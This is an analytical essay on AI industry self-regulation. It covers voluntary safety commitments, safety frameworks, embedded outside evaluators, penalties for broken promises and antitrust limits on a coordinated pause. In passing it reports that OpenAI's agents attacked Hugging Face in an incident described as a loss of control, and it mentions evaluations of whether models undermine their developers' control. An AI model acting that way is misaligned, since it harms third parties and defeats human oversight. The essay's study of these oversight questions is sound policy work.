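This is a better defence of the lobby's expertise than of its independence. If the Center's data showed that every rig needed an expensive new device, its parent organisation might already be campaigning against a rule to require one. Saving time is also a weak excuse, since the nuclear operators built a separate institute within nine months of Three Mile Island.

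It is hard to say how much safer the Center has made drilling. Even 15 years without a comparable blowout would be weak evidence, because if such a disaster happens once in 40 years on average, the chance of getting through 15 years without one is 68% even with no safety improvements.

### Which of these industries does AI resemble?

Andrew King draws on research into industry programmes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). He writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, have someone impartial check on them, and hold forums where members can revise the rules. The table adds other conditions that may explain why the nuclear programme did better, and compares them with the position of AI developers.

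| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few dozen | About 1,500, most of them outside the programme | Dozens of operators and contractors | Roughly a dozen |
| Direct competition | Weak at first | Strong | Strong | Very strong |
| Shared fate after an accident | Very strong | Strong | Strong | Likely after a catastrophe |
| Measurable performance | Good for routine operation | Good for emissions | Mixed | Poor outside set tests |
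| Inspection | Visits by expert peers | None at first, then audits of management systems | Audits of management systems | Auditors only now being hired |
| Penalties | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | No expulsions | Few from the Center itself | Few |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Can close a plant | Enforces the law but not the codes | Requires the audits | No American equivalent |

Three industries are too few to show exactly how much each of the seven conditions mattered. But shared fate alone can't explain the difference, because in all three industries a disaster at one company hurt the others. Shared fate led companies to set up a programme but didn't make them comply with it.

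The clearest advantage AI developers have over chemical and offshore oil companies is that there are few of them. They can watch each other closely, and none can expect to stay out of the group unnoticed. But one developer outside the group could still cause a catastrophe, and the number of developers could grow quickly as training methods spread.

Competition is a bigger obstacle for AI companies than for any of the other industries. Utilities with regional monopolies lost no customers by helping each other. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, and Trout describes their race for market share as existential, which pushes them to spend on new abilities before safety. Nuclear operators kept sharing after they began to compete, but by then their institute had built up 20 years of trust.

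The idea that AI companies share a fate is plausible but less certain than it is for nuclear operators. Most signatories of the White House Accord had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so their quick agreement suggests they feared for the whole industry. After a smaller accident, though, customers could switch to a rival, an option that people living near a reactor don't have.

Measurement is a serious weakness for the AI industry. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government had made thousands of plants report their emissions in the same way, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish many test scores, but they have no common public record of how often their models cause harm in use. Unlike with chemical plants, however, an outsider can run the same test on several companies' models within days.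 Such tests could support a good inspection system if evaluators got enough access.

The chemical industry's experience with certification should worry the auditors that developers have promised to hire under the Accord, because their work could easily become another check on management systems. They would learn more by trying to break the safeguards than by reading the company's procedures.

The Frontier Model Forum is as badly placed to penalise members as the chemical association, but its rule against lobbying helps it avoid the Center for Offshore Safety's main problem. Pressure from business partners might work better than expulsion. Cloud providers and large customers could refuse to deal with a developer that fails an audit, just as chemical manufacturers could refuse to deal with a distributor that failed one. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power and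 also build or finance frontier models, so they would often be judging themselves or their partners.

Some scholars reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make such comparisons, mostly about weapons and international control, and lists the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developing fast in directions that experts dispute. Hatz answers that a comparison can still be useful when a policy would not transfer, because learning why it would fail is informative. That seems right here. Although nobody can give AI companies regional monopolies, governments could still set up a regulator for them.

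The missing regulator may be the most important difference. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care for the Criminology Research Council, similarly argues that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody can force the few free-riders to comply. American AI developers face lawsuits and political pressure, but no agency licenses their models and keeps inspectors on their premises, as the commission does with reactors. A developer that ignores its auditor therefore has much less to fear than Philadelphia Electric did.

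## Do AI companies keep the commitments they make together?

AI companies were making joint promises to governments three years before the White House Accord, so they already have a record to judge. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they complied.

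Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares information with governments, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

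Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Results on information sharing varied widely between indicators.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that passes on information about risks | 7 of 16 |
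| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the first indicator because they belonged to the consortium run by NIST, the American standards agency. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used that consortium to give the government anything confidential. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the last indicator, because they had signed agreements that let government testers examine their models. Joining a body was evidently much easier than telling it anything. (The scores predate the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement of March 2025, which would probably have helped its members.)

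### Silence and failure look the same

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept the commitment. The company may have broken the commitment, or it may have kept it and not written about it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

Suppose one company keeps 90% of its promises but documents only 60% of those it keeps, while another keeps 54% and documents them all. If a score counts only the kept promises that are documented, both companies get 54%, and readers can't tell which one kept more of its promises.

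The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where the average score was about 17% and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three practices, so the others could probably have disclosed something, even though companies have good reason to withhold details that would help attackers.

High scores can mislead too. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the watermarking indicators. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter rule.

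The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% compared with about 40% for the other companies. Part of this gap exists because membership itself helped companies pass indicators on sharing. But even if it earned them two indicators each, that would explain less than 7 points of the 34-point gap.

Selection could explain most of the rest. The Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, and all six members were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments. Unlike the researchers who followed Responsible Care over several years, Wang and colleagues had data from only one point in time, so they couldn't tell whether the Forum made its members more reliable or attracted companies that were already reliable.

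### What did the Seoul promise produce?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to check, because it only requires finding out whether each company published a framework.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the original signatories had still not published one ten months after the deadline. Some of the companies that met the deadline had promised very little that was new. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

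Stelling and her colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI also assessed how much the documents commit companies to do. They scored each document on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for a company that copied the best practice on every criterion |
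|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |

These figures compare what the companies promised with what a mature industry would expect, so they don't mean that companies kept only 18% of their promises. Because AI developers have had only a few years to learn, the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. A company that copied every good practice its competitors had already adopted would score 54% overall, three times the median. An industry consortium is meant to spread such practices, and the Frontier Model Forum had been publishing reports on frameworks for most of 2025.

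Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for emerging risks that nobody had identified yet, because their frameworks concentrate on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. None of the 12 reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven scored zero on internal audit, so they may employ nobody whose job is to notice when a commitment lapses.

### How promises get weaker

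Companies weaken their norms as well as strengthen them. Stelling and colleagues found cases where a company had made a commitment weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Some of these changes are sensible, since early frameworks contained guesses that turned out to be wrong. But if a company doesn't list and explain its changes, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or lowering its standards.

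Several companies also measure the risk from their own models against what competitors have already released. If a rule allowed a company to release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, ten releases in a row at that limit would raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without anyone breaking a promise.

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 gave it a related freedom to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI first confirmed that the danger had really changed and announced the adjustment. A decent argument for this is that one company's caution protects very few people once a dangerous ability is freely available. However, such a clause lets the least careful developer, which may not belong to any consortium, lower the standard for everyone else.

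The best-known retreat is Anthropic's. Its original policy set out the safeguards each level of model ability would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped this pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds were vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models arrived before the trials finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but they had moved slowly. Finally, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company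 to build alone. For example, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That is the same reasoning as in the hypothetical six firms, where a firm that adopts a safeguard alone ends up 6 worse off. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that withdraws the pledge as that point approaches gives its rivals a reason to discount its other pledges.

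The executive's argument also supports a conditional promise, to pause if certain rivals do, at least as strongly as it supports making none. Anthropic's new policy is a partial step toward such a promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, but the industry recommendations don't bind anyone.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It would publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and publicly grade itself against a list of non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of its revisions, which some companies don't provide. By July 2026 the log listed nine versions, five of them from that year, so anyone trying to hold the company to its policy has to keep checking which version applies.

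Outside review has already produced a disagreement. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This supports the complaint that thresholds are ambiguous, and it is a good reason not to leave the company as the only judge of whether it has crossed one.

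### How much can outside assessors see?

The most ambitious check on AI companies today is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing access inside a developer. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. The essay also proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access".

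Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes it in detail. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

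| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Contact with staff | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
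| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything OpenAI declines to approve |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

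Anthropic came much closer to employee-level access than OpenAI did. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open late in the negotiations. Anthropic's other evaluators get less favorable terms than METR. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

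Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will carry out two assessments at OpenAI, but with a narrower scope than it had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside models during training. It plans to publish its findings, although its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

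OpenAI replied to critics that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a reasonable description of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thought people should welcome the programme, because nobody had forced OpenAI to choose such credible partners, but should still say plainly that it falls short of the pledge.

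The limits on conversation may matter more than the limits on documents. If an employee without approval approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Engineers working at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant exposed the sleeping operators there, but an engineer who wanted to tell Apollo about a similar problem at OpenAI would have to do so with the company's knowledge.

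Employees may still be nervous about talking to outsiders. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, at least two of whom had pressed for more outside scrutiny. The company told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Journal's story carried by Hindustan Times). Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but the fear is plausible whichever side is right about the firings.

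That earlier investigation also shows how short visits can miss things. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Spending four months on site should allow for better analysis.

OpenAI's terms do have some strengths. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from the company, can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will give that committee its unredacted findings. Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complained in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors worked under individually negotiated contracts whose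 terms the public rarely saw. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, but the complaint was fair, and both companies have now partly addressed it.

Even an assessor with excellent access may be unable to share what it finds. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

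Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. The argument is good, but it also suits a company with trade secrets, and for now the public has to rely on METR's account of the evidence. McCandlish added that the project was separate from the new embedded programme, so it isn't a test of the October terms.

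OpenAI's four assessors are studying its models and safeguards. None has announced plans to examine whether the company warns its rivals about new dangers. A developer could pass all four assessments and still keep quiet about a flaw that its competitors share.

### What does breaking a promise cost?

Assessors affect how likely a company is to get caught, and that determines how large a penalty has to be. In the six-firm example, a firm that defects while the others adopt the safeguard saves 6. If *q* is the chance that somebody catches it, the penalty *P* deters it only when

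*q·P* > 6

The penalty must therefore exceed 24 if the chance of detection is one in four, and 60 if it is one in ten. An embedded evaluator who raised the chance from one in four to three in four would cut the necessary penalty from 24 to 8. An evaluator who can see only what the company approves will raise the chance of detection by much less.

The usual penalty for breaking a commitment is bad publicity. Publicity may have helped to improve Anthropic's terms for METR, since the company announced the better terms in the same week that Reuters reported on the negotiations. But nine months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest stock market flotation ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It seems unlikely that investors would have valued the company more highly if it had kept the pledge.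 Publicity also works only on promises that outsiders can check.

A consortium could expel a member and stop sharing other companies' warnings with it, but the remaining members would lose the expelled company's warnings and fees.

A third possibility is American consumer law, which forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It might also cover a safety promise that was specific and that customers relied on. However, Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. If a company promised only to consider a pause and then decided against one, it would be very hard to prove that it had deceived anyone.

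State law is more direct, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. If a violation had a one-in-four chance of being detected, a single $1 million fine would deter a company only if the violation saved it less than $250,000. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI's researchers each spend about $600 a day on AI tokens, so a hundred of them would spend $250,000 in just over four days. Fines for repeated violations could add up to more, but what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

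The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can't violate a commitment that its framework doesn't contain. Anthropic responds to such laws partly with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it might not be fined for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements, five for governing AI and one based on international nuclear inspections, and rated laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. He rated the American regulator of medical devices as strong on accountability because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. These are one analyst's ratings, but no state or federal agency can yet recall a frontier model because its developer broke a commitment it made with other companies.

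The most serious consequence so far is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general described as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit by a state could cost far more than a fine under SB 53. But California sued only after an attack that the whole industry had heard about, and a company that took the same risks but was lucky enough to avoid such an attack would probably never have been sued.

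## When does cooperation on safety break competition law or shut out rivals?

California is suing OpenAI, accusing it of carelessness, two months after four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making such decisions together, so it limits what an AI consortium can do even when its members have good motives.

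Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts enforce the ban only against unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output, are illegal *per se*, so a court won't consider the firms' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

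*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applied these rules to AI developers. In October 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight applied them to "pacing agreements", in which developers agree to advance more slowly.

| Conduct | Likely treatment in an American court | What adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Telling rivals about a vulnerability | Weighed by its effects, and probably legal | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
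| Adopting a common safety test | Weighed by its effects, and usually legal | Letting competitors use the test to exclude a rival |
| Jointly refusing to deal with a firm that fails | Sometimes illegal outright | Withholding something the firm can't compete without |
| Agreeing to slow development | Could well be illegal outright | Binding commitments between the firms |

A warning about a jailbreak helps every recipient make a better product and contains nothing about prices or customers. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most collaboration of this kind. The risk comes from other information the companies reveal. A developer that lets a rival test an unreleased model also shows roughly what it will sell next, and the two may then compete less fiercely without agreeing to. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members use each other's information reduce this risk.

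Competitors may also write a test together, as they do for thousands of ordinary products. But each developer should decide for itself whether to release a model that does badly on it, because if they all promise to hold back such models, they have also agreed on output.

Cloud providers could pressure a careless developer by refusing to rent it computing power. Each can generally make that choice alone, but a joint refusal is legally riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had refused to approve its gas burner and that utilities wouldn't supply gas to anyone who used it. The manufacturer also alleged that the association's tests weren't objective and that competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an outright violation. Since 1985, courts have mostly treated joint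 refusals as outright violations only when the group has market power or controls something a competitor needs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might well meet one of those conditions if they acted together.

### Why is an agreed pause so risky?

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer should stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers should then pause similar work until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead assessed the four versions of their scheme:

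- If each developer decides for itself, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
- If the developers sign a contract with each other, a court could easily treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each signs separately with the same auditor, they have a better defence, but one company's failure still stops another company's work.
- If a law requires the pause, the companies don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

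OpenAI did something like the first after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, it paused reinforcement learning training and work on its next Astra model. The pause didn't require a waiver. But a firm that slows down alone takes on all of the disadvantage, like the lone adopter among the six hypothetical firms, so companies have the least reason to make the kind of pause that is legally safest.

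According to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating. But each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not work as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developer. That distinction is a little weak, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, but the scale of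 the danger is different.

Legal risk also depends on how an agreement is worded and structured. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables face much less risk under competition law than companies that promise to slow down together. Embedding evaluators is less risky still, because a developer can let outsiders in without making any agreement with its competitors.

### How is European law different?

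Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban, but companies can try to justify any kind of agreement, including a limit on output. They must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

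In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission let appliance makers agree to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. It took into account the environmental benefits to society as well as buyers' savings on electricity. AI developers could make a similar argument for a pause, but if every leading company joined, it would be hard to show that substantial competition remained. A European exemption wouldn't protect them from an American lawsuit.

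### What protection do companies have now?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their loss, but they can recover only the loss itself if the Act covers the project and the participants have notified the government. For example, if a covered project cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the companies would owe $120 million if they had notified the government and $360 million if they had not.

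Developers could probably use the Act for joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, or for building a shared benchmark. However, Felstead notes that the Act protects people "making or performing a contract", so informal cooperation may not be covered. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, which probably rules out a pause.

The Act also covers organisations that write standards, if their procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to qualify as one of these because its board consists of company representatives. This part of the Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in its work.

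Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. In 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it didn't intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cyberattacks. But the department can change its mind, and its letter doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. Felstead suggests that AI developers had not asked for a letter because they might be more exposed than before if the department refused to answer.

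The 2015 cyber-sharing law contains a true antitrust exemption, but only for information and assistance related to cyber threats, and it is about to expire.

Until December 2024, companies also had official guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones", which covered groups with no more than 20% of a market and research projects that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. The government withdrew the guidelines, opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and had issued none by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

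Even the old safety zones would have suited AI badly. To be useful, a consortium needs to include nearly every frontier developer, but each added member would have made it less likely to qualify, because its combined market share would grow and fewer independent rivals would remain.

### What did AI companies ask for in 2026?

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

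Other requests seem to have gone further. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. But on 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said no company had contacted his office. The companies may have gone to other officials first, or approached the department later.

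Woodward offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He also said the government was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks so that it covers AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Under that guidance, companies may exchange technical details of threats if they leave out matters such as prices and business plans.

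Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was less welcoming. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption, and one of them, Jonathan Kanter, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse.

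The officials have a good case on information sharing, which is probably legal already. Their answer is much less help to a company that wants to join a verified pause, because new guidance on technical warnings wouldn't cover a pause. Such guidance also can't stop private lawsuits. The Justice Department published a memo about AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as advice on companies' own compliance with existing laws, not on agreements between competitors.

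The consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk.

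That last argument could discourage companies from asking officials for permission, which is surely the wrong incentive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but want each company to take responsibility for itself.

Proving an agreement may be the plaintiffs' hardest task. Executives who publicly support a slowdown haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough. But OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if those talks covered the pace of development.

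### Which safe harbour would help?

The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill modelled on the cyber-sharing exemption. It would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". The government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the bill and separately proposes amending the 1993 Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger and result from a transparent, time-limited process open to review.

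| Law or proposal | Warning rivals | Building a common test | Pausing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 research act | Probably, under a contract | Probably, under a contract | No |
| 2015 cyber-sharing law | Only about cyber threats | No | No |
| Law Reform Institute's draft | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Felstead's amendment to the 1993 act | As now | As now | Yes, within limits |
| A legal duty to pause | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

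The institute's draft would mainly reassure companies about conduct that is probably legal. This could still be useful, because a nervous lawyer can block a warning that a court would have allowed. An agreement to pause needs protection more, but an exemption for pauses is also easier to abuse, since companies could agree to delay a product they didn't want to spend money on anyway.

A legal duty to pause would largely avoid the problem, because legislators rather than competitors would decide when to stop. Anthropic's chief executive moved in this direction in November, setting out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Without a new law, the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act. It allows officials to arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants an antitrust defence, but nobody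 has established that a pause in AI development would qualify.

### How rivals have captured safety standards

Officials' suspicion that cooperation on safety may shut out rivals has some basis in history. In two well-known cases, established manufacturers used a respected safety organisation to keep a competitor's product out of the market.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel sold a competing device with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer.

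One of McDonnell & Miller's vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the engineers' boiler code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a letter asking whether the code allowed a time delay. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply that suggested a delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

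Hydrolevel learned from a former customer about the reply and complained. The society issued a partial correction, but Hydrolevel's sales continued to suffer and it eventually went out of business. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The volunteers had used its reputation, and the society was in the best position to prevent that.

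*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) was about the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. A panel of the National Fire Protection Association had agreed to add plastic pipes to its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its 1980 annual meeting, where organisers directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals.

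The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted against it, the other members supported it by 390 to 164. The steel producers argued that plastic pipes could give off toxic fumes in a fire, which may have been a reasonable concern. But a jury found that they had subverted the association's process, even though they had not broken any of its rules.

Their lawyers argued that influencing a code that governments adopt is a form of lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was private and some of its voters had a financial interest in the result. A company that persuades legislators to pass the same unfair rule would usually be exempt, so having a government set the standards doesn't by itself protect small competitors.

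These cases suggest several safeguards for an AI consortium.

| What went wrong | Safeguard | How it might work in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor helped to plan the question, and an ally wrote the answer | Exclude people with a stake, and require several others to approve each ruling | Google's staff don't judge whether xAI's new safeguard is good enough |
| Hydrolevel learned of the ruling from a customer | Tell affected companies first and publish the ruling with reasons | A developer can respond before a consortium announces that its model failed |
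| The competitor's executive had become the subcommittee's chairman by the time Hydrolevel complained | Send appeals to people outside the original group | Independent experts rerun a disputed test |
| Steel producers packed the meeting | Close the list of voters early and cap each interest group's share | Closed-model companies can't outvote everyone else |

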